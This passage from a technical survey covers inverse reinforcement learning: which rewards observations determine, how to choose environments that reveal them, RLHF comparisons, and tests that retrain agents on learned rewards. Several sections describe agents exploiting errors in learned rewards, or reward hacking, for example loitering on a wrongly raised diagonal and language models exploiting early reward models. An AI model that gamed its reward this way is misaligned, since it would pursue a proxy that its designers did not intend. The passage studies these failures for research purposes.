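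The experiment used a 6 by 6 grid with four moves. One agent acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. After each move, the wind pushed the agent one step further with probability $\beta$, which was set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Each agent acted at a temperature of 0.3 and supplied between 1,000 and 1,000,000 recordings of 100 steps. Each of the ten true rewards assigned 1 or −1 at random to ten state-action pairs. The algorithm ran for 30,000 steps from a random initial reward.

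They then used the learned rewards in two new environments. One had a south wind of strength 1. The other had no wind but rearranged the actions, so that "up" moved the agent right and "right" moved it down. As $\beta$ increased, the second principal angle between the two original environments grew, the learned rewards came closer to the true ones, and planners that used them lost less in both new environments. The improvement was larger in the grid with rearranged actions. More recordings also brought the learned reward closer to the true one, but the method needed a very large number of them.

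At a wind strength of 0.01, the two agents faced almost the same dynamics, and the reward the algorithm found depended heavily on its random starting point. The data hardly constrained the reward in some directions, so the algorithm tended to stay near its initial guess there. An observer can check for this problem by running the algorithm from several starting points and comparing the results.

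## Choosing which mazes to show the agent

Observing the agent in two mazes can determine a reward that neither maze determines alone, but some pairs reveal far more than others. An experimenter who can add walls or change where moves lead can watch the agent in one maze, work out what is still unknown about the reward, and design the next maze to reveal it.

### An observer who can set any dynamics

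In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much an observer with complete control over the dynamics could learn about an agent's reward. The agent is optimal, its reward depends only on the state, and the observer sees its whole policy in each environment. Even this observer cannot determine the reward's scale or an added constant, so Amin and Singh rescaled every reward to run from 0 to 1. They excluded agents with a constant reward, which may behave in any way. The observer can recover the rescaled reward to any desired accuracy with a small number of experiments.

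In an example with four cells, A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 5, 3 and 12, which rescale to 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 1. The observer starts by looking for the best and worst cells. In the first experiment, the agent can either stay in its cell or move to a partner cell, with A paired with B and C with D. The agent ends up in B and D, so these are at least as good as their partners. The second experiment pairs B with D and A with C, which shows that D is the best cell and A the worst.

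The observer now makes A and D absorbing. In B and C, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to D with probability $p$ and to A otherwise. On the rescaled reward, the gamble is worth $p$ per step, so the agent takes it when $p$ is greater than the reward of its current cell. Each answer halves the range of possible rewards:

| Experiment | $p$ in B | Choice in B | Range for B | $p$ in C | Choice in C | Range for C |
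|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | gamble | 0 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.375 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 | gamble | 0 to 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.3125 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.0625 | stay | 0.0625 to 0.125 |

This search covers all the cells at once, so a larger grid needs few extra experiments. With $d$ cells and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the number of experiments is of order $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For 25 cells and an error of 0.01, 16 experiments are enough.

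### Adding known rewards

The gambles require random transitions, which a deterministic grid does not have. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the observer can use known rewards instead. In their setting, a person faces a series of tasks, and the reward in each is the sum of a hidden part, which never changes, and a known part specific to that task. For a driver, the hidden part might include courtesy to pedestrians, and the known part might be a reward for parking.

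If the observer can choose the tasks, one deterministic environment is enough to recover the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. From every cell, the person can either stay or move to a reference cell, whose reward is set to 0 by convention. The observer adds a known amount to the reward of each other cell and sees whether the person stays. If A is the reference cell and B has a hidden reward of 0.3, the person stays in B as long as the added amount is above −0.3. Halving the range of possible rewards with each task, as before, takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ tasks to reach precision $\epsilon$, however many cells there are. The known added amounts also fix the scale of the rewards.

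Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible hidden rewards and plans with the one at its centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half. With $d$ unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most

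$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

For a grid of 25 cells, including the reference cell, and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to about 6,300. Amin and colleagues prove that every algorithm makes at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes in the worst case, so there may be room for improvement.

A learner can make few mistakes without having identified the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can repeat the first demonstration and learn nothing more. When the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of whole policies, each trajectory should start in the cell where the learner went wrong, because one from the usual start might never reach that cell.

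### An observer who can only move walls

An observer who can only build walls cannot send the agent straight from one corner of a maze to another, but can still compare rewards by changing the distances between cells. Suppose one cell has a reward of 10, another has a reward of 1, and the agent discounts by 0.8 per step. An agent in the cell with the smaller reward leaves for the larger one if it is 11 steps away, but stays if it is 12. The observer can conclude from these choices that the smaller reward is between $0.8^{11}\approx0.086$ and $0.8^{10}\approx0.107$ times the larger.

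Amin and Singh give a general rule for choosing from a restricted list of environments. Each observed policy adds a set of Ng and Russell's inequalities, and the feasible rewards are those that satisfy all of them. For each environment on the list, the observer calculates the smallest volume of the feasible set that the agent's behaviour could rule out, then picks the environment where this minimum is largest.

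This greedy rule optimizes only the next experiment, but it is close to the best possible because an experiment never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have removed earlier. If the best strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with $n$ experiments, the greedy rule comes within $\epsilon$ of that reduction with $n\ln(V/\epsilon)$ experiments, where $V$ bounds the initial volume.

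Amin and Singh tested an approximate version on 10 by 10 mazes. One random cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They measured the largest error in any cell, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and penalty coefficient left an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The greedy rule, which compared only 10 randomly drawn mazes in each round, reached 0.97 after 16 mazes and was still improving at the end, while the random methods seemed to have stopped improving. But the observer saw the agent's complete policy every time, which would require many recordings in practice.

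### The maze where the current guess would do worst

Reducing the volume of the feasible set can waste experiments on rewards that make no difference to how the agent should act. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the maze in which the observer's present knowledge would lead to the largest loss. The observer has a probability for each possible reward $R$, given the recordings so far, and chooses the dynamics $T$ that solve

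$$\max_T\;\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^\pi_{R,T}\big].$$

Here $V^*_{R,T}$ is the best possible return under $R$, and $V^\pi_{R,T}$ is the return of policy $\pi$. The inner minimum is the expected loss of an observer who plans as well as possible without knowing the reward. The observer's best plan is optimal for the average reward.

For example, suppose an observer of the three-cell corridor believes that a reward of 1 is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 3, and the agent starts in cell 2. In the open corridor, a planner who knew which cell had the reward would get a return of 9, while one who had to guess would get 9 or 0, for an expected loss of 4.5. If the passage between cells 1 and 2 is closed, going right is the best plan under both rewards, so the expected loss is 0. The rule therefore chooses the open corridor, where the agent will probably head for the rewarding cell.

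In the main maze experiment, the agent gets a reward of 1 in each of three goal cells and −1 in lava cells. The observer can move walls but not goals or lava, and sees two trajectories in each of three mazes. When the rule selected the mazes, the observer located all three goals and most of the lava. In a single fixed maze, the agent kept going to the nearest goal, so the observer never learned about the other two. The observer also didn't find all the goals with three random mazes. This comparison is more an illustration than a measurement, since random mazes differ between runs.

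Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted the rule to simulated control tasks, which are too large for exact probabilities. They combined it with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, using one shared state-only reward and a separate shaping function for each environment. To measure uncertainty, they compared the shared reward with the rewards learned from each environment on its own. Every method used 50 demonstrations. The table shows returns in test environments where the observer had never seen the agent act, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100.

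| Source of demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by the rule | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Using more than one environment helped, or at least did no harm, on every task. The evidence for choosing the environments carefully is weaker, because random choice did slightly better on two of the four tasks. In the Swimmer task, copying the demonstrator's actions scored 130, far more than any reward-learning method.

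### Curvature as a measure of information

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves a result on how many demonstrations an observer needs, which neither the loss-based rule nor its experiments show. The result applies to a soft-optimal agent with a fixed number of decisions and no discounting. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. The observer chooses from a fixed list of dynamics and wants a reward that works well in all of them.

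They measure information by the same curvature that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use to weight errors, the matrix of second derivatives of the best achievable return. Here $\mathcal H_P(\theta)$ is this matrix under dynamics $P$. If the dynamics are deterministic and there is one starting cell, the curvature in a direction $v$ is

$$v^\top\mathcal H_P(\theta)\,v=\frac1\lambda\operatorname{Var}\big[v\cdot\phi(\tau)\big],$$

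where $\phi(\tau)$ contains the feature totals along the agent's route $\tau$. The variance is zero in the flat directions, where a change in the weights adds the same amount to the return of every route.

The corridor again makes a small example. Let the agent start in cell 2 and make two decisions at a temperature of 1, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the three cells. It makes its first decision in cell 2 and its second in either cell 1 or cell 3. It goes right with probability 0.73, so changing the cells' rewards by $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ gives a curvature of

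$$0.73\times0.27\times(v_1-v_3)^2\approx0.20\,(v_1-v_3)^2.$$

Recordings from the open corridor therefore reveal the difference between the rewards of cells 1 and 3, but nothing about cell 2. With the passage between cells 1 and 2 closed, the agent makes its second decision in cell 2 or cell 3, and the curvature becomes $0.20(v_2-v_3)^2$.

Villin and colleagues use the term "identifiable subspace" for the directions that one set of dynamics can reveal. In this example, each corridor has a one-dimensional identifiable subspace. Together these subspaces span two dimensions, which is everything except an added constant.

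### Choosing the most informative dynamics

The observer adds up the curvature from all the recordings so far to get a matrix $\mathcal H_k$. The information gain of dynamics $P$ is the largest ratio of new to existing information in any direction that the list can reveal:

$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^\top\mathcal H_P\,v}{v^\top\mathcal H_k\,v}.$$

After nine recordings in the open corridor and one in the closed corridor, the gain is 1/9 for the open corridor and 1 for the closed one. The observer should therefore use the closed corridor next.

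Villin and colleagues prove that a planner that uses the learned reward in $P$ loses at most the product of a constant, the same $g_k(P)$, and a measure of the remaining statistical error. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the dynamics with the largest gain.

The true curvature depends on the unknown reward. In the example, the factor 0.20 would be 0.25 if all three cells had the same reward. Villin and colleagues therefore divide the method into two phases. In the warm-up phase, the observer cycles through the whole list of environments until the estimated reward is reliable enough to calculate the curvatures. In the active phase, the observer uses the current estimate to calculate the gain of every environment, records the agent in the one with the largest gain, and updates the estimate.

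Suppose there are $n$ rounds with $m$ recordings each, and the warm-up takes up at most half the rounds. For deterministic dynamics, the loss in every environment on the list is then at most of order

$$\frac{\lambda\,d_U^2}{nm},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d_U$ is the number of dimensions that the whole list can reveal. The theorem also requires $m$ to be no larger than $d_U$ times the square of the number of decisions. The loss thus falls in proportion to the number of recordings, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had shown for fixed dynamics.

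The length of the list affects only the warm-up. If a list contains nine copies of the open corridor and one closed corridor, an observer who cycles through it makes only 10 of 100 recordings in the closed corridor, while one who follows the information gain divides them about equally between the two kinds of corridor.

The theoretical warm-up is far too long to use. In the experiments of Villin and colleagues, the agent made 100 decisions at a temperature of 0.05. Their formulas imply that the warm-up condition could not hold before several million rounds, but the experiments ran for only 100 rounds. The theorem therefore explains why the method might work but does not guarantee the experimental results.

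A second theorem covers dynamics not on the list. The loss then has an extra term for directions that matter in the new environment but no listed environment reveals. If only the open corridor is on the list, the observer never learns the reward of cell 2, which matters in the closed corridor. A more varied list can reduce this term, but more recordings do not.

### Random environments and 100 mazes

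The first experiments used lists of ten randomly generated deterministic environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave each method 100 recordings. Villin and colleagues varied how much the environments on a list differed, as measured by principal angles. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well. Active choice helped most on the "arbitrarily diverse" lists, where some environments were similar and others were unlike the rest. On these lists, it concentrated on the environments that transferred well to the rest and on the most isolated one.

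They then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments with random transitions. The table gives the worst loss in any of them, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
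| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the agent's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the arbitrarily diverse lists, active choice without a warm-up reduced the loss by about a third compared with cycling. On the uniformly diverse lists, the difference was small, since no environment stood out. Those lists may also have been less diverse than intended. The search that generated them used a target of 45° for the second principal angle, but the reported average is about 2°.

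The second set of experiments used lists of 100 mazes, each with 49 cells, four moves and a waiting action. The agent started in the top left corner and got a reward only for waiting in one of three goal cells. Active choice without a warm-up brought the worst loss on the list down to the same level with 20 recordings as cycling did with 100. With a warm-up of a third of the budget, it caught up after about 60. Active choice also did better than cycling on lists of 5 and 20 mazes. Choosing all the mazes in advance, using curvatures calculated for an agent with no preferences, did worse than cycling.

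Choosing which mazes to show the agent mostly speeds up learning its reward. Kim and colleagues' result implies that, because the agent has a deadline and can wait, unlimited recordings from a single open maze would determine the reward of every reachable cell up to a constant. But with only 100 recordings, the choice of maze matters a great deal.

### Mazes with no reachable goal

In about a third of the mazes, walls blocked the agent from reaching any goal. The active method often chose these mazes, which seems to waste recordings.

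In a maze with a reachable goal, an agent at a temperature of 0.05 walks to the goal and waits there. Its routes vary little, so the curvature is small in most directions, and the observer learns little about the other cells. In the two-decision corridor, an agent at this temperature with a reward of 1 in cell 3 goes left only once in about 500 million recordings. If all the cells had the same reward, it would go left half the time, and the variance of its route would be over 100 million times as large.

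When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the agent chooses evenly among its actions, which earns it an entropy bonus of $0.05\times\log5\approx0.08$ per step. If waiting in one of the reachable cells had a reward of 0.2, the agent would stay there most of the time once it had found the cell. An observer who sees the agent keep wandering can therefore rule out such a reward in many cells from a single recording.

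An unsolvable maze can give information about the reward if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, because such an agent chooses evenly when every action is equally good. In the earlier example with the closed passage, it goes right from cell 2 with probability 0.71 if the reward is in cell 3, and with probability 0.5 if the reward is out of reach in cell 1. An observer with enough recordings could tell these cases apart. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe unsolvable mazes as giving no information at all, although their Bayesian algorithm assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent. Their description is right for an optimal agent that breaks ties in an unknown way, since that agent can do anything when no reward is within reach. Their rule tends to avoid unsolvable mazes because an observer who plans badly there loses almost nothing.

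### When the demonstrator is a person

The results of Villin and colleagues apply to small environments where the observer can list every state and knows the transition probabilities. The reward must be linear in known features, and the observer must calculate a new policy for many environments in every round. They suggest that the last layer of a neural network could supply the features in larger problems, but have not tested this.

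The observer must also know the temperature, because a wrong value adds a loss that grows with the square of the relative error and does not shrink with more recordings. Villin and colleagues prove this for any demonstrator who acts on a slightly wrong reward, if the same wrong reward explains the behaviour in every maze.

Mazes without a reachable goal may be the most informative about a soft-optimal agent, but they may also be where a human demonstrator is least likely to behave like one. Instead of wandering evenly, a person might search for a hidden way through or give up and stand still. If they stood still, inverse reinforcement learning would infer a reward for waiting where they stopped.

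## Rewards fitted to a fixed set of trajectories

A person who watches recordings of an agent can score each one or say which of two is better. The evidence about the reward then comes from the person's judgements instead of the agent's choices. The agent's policy affects this evidence only by determining which trajectories are in the data. Developers train language models this way and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

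### What scores and comparisons determine

Suppose the person judges a trajectory by its return. A score then gives the observer the exact return $G(\tau)$. In a comparison, the person sometimes makes mistakes, and makes more of them when the two returns are close. The usual formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2)]}},$$

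where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. An observer who knows $\beta$ and has unlimited comparisons can calculate the difference between any two returns in the data. Noisy comparisons therefore give the same information as exact scores, apart from one unknown number added to every return.

Skalse and colleagues work out what this determines if the data cover every possible trajectory from the agent's starting cells. Let $d(s,a)$ be a change to the reward that no comparison can detect, so that it adds the same amount to every trajectory. It must then also add the same amount, $P(s)$, to every continuation from a given cell $s$, because the observer can compare two trajectories that reach $s$ by the same moves and differ only afterwards. A continuation that begins with action $a$ and moves to $s'$ gains $d(s,a)+\gamma P(s')$, so

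$$d(s,a)=P(s)-\gamma P(s').$$

This is potential shaping again, except that $P$ must be equal in all starting cells, because the observer can compare trajectories from different starting cells. If the data are exact returns, $P$ must be 0 there.

The table counts the free numbers among the corridor's six rewards for states and actions.

| Data | Every trajectory starts in cell 1 | Trajectories start in all three cells |
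|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal policy | 3 | 3 |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | 3 | 1 |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | 2 | 0 |

Comparisons reveal no more than a soft-optimal policy does if there is a single starting cell, but they reveal more if there are several, because the agent chooses only its actions and never where it starts. The alternative reward that adds 10 in cell 2 and subtracts 9 for moving there raises every return from cell 2 by 10 and leaves every return from cell 1 unchanged. The agent behaves the same under both rewards, but a person comparing a trajectory from cell 1 with one from cell 2 would usually answer differently.

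Comparisons also reveal more than a policy does if the dynamics are random and the reward depends on the next state. A policy depends only on the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, but a recording's score reflects the reward of the outcome that occurred. Neither kind of data reveals the rewards of impossible transitions.

The person may also compare trajectory fragments of any length, starting from any cell. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, with no ambiguity from shaping or an added constant. The proof compares a single move with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the person prefers the move with probability $p$, its reward is $\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the corridor at $\beta=1$, a person with the true reward would prefer the move right from cell 2 over the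 empty fragment 50% of the time, while a person with the alternative reward would prefer it 99.995% of the time.

Few people could say whether one move is better than none, and most data sets contain only segments of equal length. Adding a constant to every reward then changes both segments' returns by the same amount, so the comparisons do not determine the constant, which can matter in a task that ends. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 segment pairs with synthetic labels to each set of human comparisons in a small-grid experiment to make up for this kind of ambiguity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that rewards are easier to identify if people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best behaviour available, instead of by its summed reward.

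A person who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the returns. Skalse and colleagues show that, for fragments, this order never determines the scale of the reward. Depending on the environment, it may leave much more undetermined, at most any change that keeps zero rewards at zero and preserves the order of the others. In the corridor, the order determines everything but the scale, because the true rewards are all 0 or 1. The order of complete trajectories is enough to find the best route in a deterministic grid. It may not be enough if the dynamics are random, because the agent then has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

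### Comparing the 70 shortest routes

Real data never contain every trajectory. Suppose the recordings from the 5 by 5 grid contain only the 70 shortest routes from $(1,1)$ to $(5,5)$, and a person compares these routes as often as the observer likes. The observer knows that the reward is state-only. In this calculation, the goal counts as an ordinary cell whose reward the agent collects once, on arrival. The calculation is not a published result.

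Take two routes that differ in a single corner. From $(x,y)$, one goes right and then up, through $(x+1,y)$. The other goes up and then right, through $(x,y+1)$. They meet again at $(x+1,y+1)$ after the same number of moves, so the difference between their returns is

$$\gamma^{k}\,[R(x+1,y)-R(x,y+1)],$$

where $k$ is the number of moves from the start to either of the two cells. The comparison therefore gives the difference between the rewards of two neighbouring cells on one diagonal. By swapping other corners, the observer can compare all the cells on that diagonal with each other.

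The routes provide no information about how the rewards on one diagonal compare with those on another. Every shortest route visits exactly one cell on each diagonal, always at the same step, so adding a constant to the reward of every cell on a diagonal raises all 70 returns by the same amount.

| Moves from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
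| Cells on the diagonal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Differences determined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 |

The comparisons determine 16 of the 25 directions and leave the level of each of the 9 diagonals free. Of the 70 routes, 17 well-chosen ones are enough to determine the same 16 directions. Exact returns would determine one more direction, the discounted sum of the nine levels, so the visit-count matrix has rank 17.

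If all the recordings come from the right-first agent, they show the same route, so a person learns nothing about the reward by comparing them. An exact score would give only that route's return.

### A raised diagonal

The free levels do no harm while the agent must take a shortest route, because every reward that fits the comparisons ranks the 70 routes correctly. Calculation also shows that they can do harm once the agent may take longer routes.

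Suppose the fitted reward equals the true one except on the middle diagonal, which runs from $(1,5)$ to $(5,1)$, where it is 2 instead of −1. This raises the return of every shortest route by $3\times0.9^4\approx1.97$, so all the comparisons have the same results as before.

Under the fitted reward, an optimal planner that may take any number of moves goes to the corner $(5,1)$ and pushes against the wall forever. This returns about 9.68 from the start, while a shortest route returns −3.73. Under the true reward, the same behavior returns −10 and a shortest route returns −5.70.

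The error does not have to be this large. Suppose a diagonal that is $j$ moves from the goal is too high by $c$. By waiting for one step there, the planner gains

$$0.9\,(c-0.9^{\,j-1}),$$

so it loiters whenever $c$ exceeds $0.9^{\,j-1}$. For the middle diagonal, the threshold is 0.729. The fitted reward there is then still negative, at −0.271 per step, but paying that forever costs no more than making the remaining moves to the goal. The threshold is 1 next to the goal and 0.48 at the start. The planner can loiter on any diagonal short of the goal, since each of them has a cell beside an outer wall.

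Exact scores would not prevent this. Raising the reward of the middle diagonal by 3 and lowering that of the starting cell by 1.97 leaves the return of every shortest route unchanged, and the planner still loiters in the corner. Knowing that an optimal agent had chosen these routes freely would rule out both rewards, because under either one the agent would have stayed on the diagonal. A person who compares only shortest routes has no opportunity to reject loitering.

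Adding some longer recordings would solve the problem. One example is a route along the bottom row that pushes against the wall once at $(5,1)$ and then continues to the goal. At $\beta=1$, a person with the true reward prefers the direct route to this one with probability 0.61, but the fitted reward gives 0.21. If the goal's reward is known to be 0, eight such recordings, each with one push on a different diagonal, determine the eight remaining levels. With the 17 shortest routes, that makes 25 recordings for 24 unknown rewards.

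### Training a new agent from scratch

Many algorithms collect such recordings automatically, because they train an agent on the reward while still fitting it. The agent generates trajectories, a person compares random pairs of segments, the algorithm fits a neural network to the comparisons, and the agent trains further on the new reward. If the fitted reward has a raised diagonal, the agent starts to loiter there, the person sees this, and the next fit can correct the level.

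Researchers usually evaluated these algorithms by measuring how well this agent performed. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this does not test the reward, because the agent, which they call the sampler, trains on a succession of rewards and may have learned good behaviour from an earlier version. They therefore froze the final reward, used it to train a new agent, the relearner, from a random starting point, and measured both agents by the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues had tried the same test on Atari games in 2018, but covered it in only half a page of a longer paper.

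McKinney and colleagues' continuous-control experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends on its forward speed and the effort it uses. They drew artificial labels from the Bradley–Terry model instead of collecting human judgements. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, up to a total of 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

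More training improved the sampler but made the relearners worse. In an example with 8 million steps, nearly all the compared segments came from behaviour with a high true reward, whereas in one with 1 million steps they covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that with mostly good segments, the network fits the high-reward region closely but is a poor guide for a new agent, which starts out behaving badly and must find that region. This fits the data, but they did not test it separately, for example by adding poor segments to the comparisons from a long run.

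Their tabular experiment used a 20 by 20 grid divided by a wall with a two-cell gap into an "inside" half and an "outside" half. The rewards range from −1 to 10, and the agent does well by staying inside. The experiment used 2,500 comparisons of 30-step fragments, a tenth of them from the agent's initial random behaviour, and was run with 20 random seeds. The relearner was the exact soft-optimal policy for the frozen reward at a temperature of 0.1, so incomplete training could not explain a failure.

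With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so few comparisons covered the outside half. The network sometimes gave a cell there a higher reward than any cell inside, and the relearner went to that cell. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers hardly changed. If the errors of the five networks are independent and equally large, averaging reduces their spread to $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ of its former size, so a false reward is less likely to exceed the real ones.

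In a simpler 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner, the learned reward began to move away from the true one after about 400,000 steps, as measured by a distance that ignores shaping and scale. But longer training did not make the relearners noticeably worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest this may be because the sampler in a small grid tends either to find the optimal policy for the current reward, in which case a relearner does too, or to explore so little that learning fails altogether.

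### Three causes of failure

A new agent can fail on a learned reward for different reasons, which need different remedies. The 5 by 5 grid has an example of each.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No data of this kind could distinguish the rewards | The level of a diagonal, if all recordings are shortest routes | Another kind of recording, or an assumption about the reward |
| The data lack some transitions | The reward of $(1,5)$, if no recorded route goes there | More varied recordings of the same kind |
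| The fitted model is wrong where the data are sufficient | A wrong difference between two cells that many comparisons cover | More comparisons or a better fit |

In a small grid, the observer can check which of these applies. For each pair of trajectories compared, the observer subtracts one trajectory's row of the visit-count matrix from the other's. The rank of these differences is the number of directions that the comparisons determine. With ten shortest routes, the rank is at most 9. All 70 shortest routes give a rank of 16, so the remaining routes could supply at least seven more directions. The nine levels would remain unknown even with all 70. An error in a direction that the recorded comparisons determine must come from the fit or from too few labels.

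By this test, the failures in the 20 by 20 grid came from cells missing from the data, which the network filled with arbitrary values, and not from an ambiguity that all data of this kind share. If a blocked move leaves the agent where it is, comparisons of all possible 30-step fragments would determine a state-only reward up to an added constant, because all the cells are linked in the sense used for state-only rewards. The constant makes no difference to an agent that acts forever. Averaging five networks made the arbitrary values less extreme but added no information about the outside half, so the average would also have missed a large true reward there.

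HalfCheetah is harder to diagnose because missing data and a flexible model probably both contributed. The true reward is nearly linear in the network's inputs, so an observer who knew this would have only a few weights to estimate and might manage with segments of good behaviour alone. The network could represent far more complicated rewards, which made the missing segments more important.

### Retraining tests from 2025 and 2026

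Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeated the test of McKinney and colleagues with a different learning method. The method starts from a handwritten reward that leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimises it, then uses comparisons between trajectories to learn a correction for each transition. If the handwritten reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, either raising the return of the better one or lowering that of the worse one could fix the ranking, and the comparison does not determine which to do. The method favours lowering the worse one's return, on the assumption that handwritten rewards usually go wrong by assigning too much reward.

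Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents from different random seeds on the repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring, and the agents were nearly optimal in all three. Training for longer than during the repair improved the result in the pandemic simulation, but much longer training made the agent worse in glucose monitoring. They therefore recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. The glucose monitoring agent probably got worse because it eventually found behaviour that nobody had compared, although the experiment does not establish this. The results are averages over only three seeds.

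Other experiments in the same paper support the idea that the composition of the data matters. Each comparison normally pairs a trajectory from the current agent with one from a reference policy. When both trajectories in half the pairs came from the current agent, learning was less stable and needed more comparisons, although the final result was better in the pandemic simulation. Replacing the reference policy with a random one made little difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy matters because of the states and actions it covers, not how well it performs. The handwritten reward also helps, since the method did not reach near-optimal behaviour in a small grid when a randomly initialised network replaced it.

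*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of comparing, fitting and training with language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and the models being trained had 410 million. Restarting each round from the original model was robust but limited how far the model could improve. Models that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover if they had exploited errors in an early reward. Fitting each reward to the comparisons from all rounds so far, which keeps the early, worse answers in the data, was the most effective choice. This agrees with the explanation that McKinney and colleagues gave for HalfCheetah. Some exploitation of the reward remained after four rounds with every method.

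*IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward behind a language model that has already gone through such training. It tests the reconstructed reward by using it to train a second model from the same starting point as the first. The second model achieved 96–99% of the first one's improvement under the original reward. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers, it preferred the second model's 45.8–49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This test is easier than the one McKinney and colleagues used, because the second model begins as a competent language model, close to the behaviour in the data, while a relearner begins with random behaviour and may reach parts of the environment that the data do not cover.

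Some evaluations do not retrain an agent. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns rewards from fixed recordings. On a maze task and a simulated kitchen, it measures how well an agent performs with these rewards, and reports results that are the best or close to the best in most settings. On two higher-dimensional tasks, pushing an object and turning a pen with a robotic hand, it only checks whether the learned reward can distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. A reward can pass such a check and still be useless for training. The reward with the raised middle diagonal ranks all 70 shortest routes correctly, but an agent that optimises it never reaches the goal.
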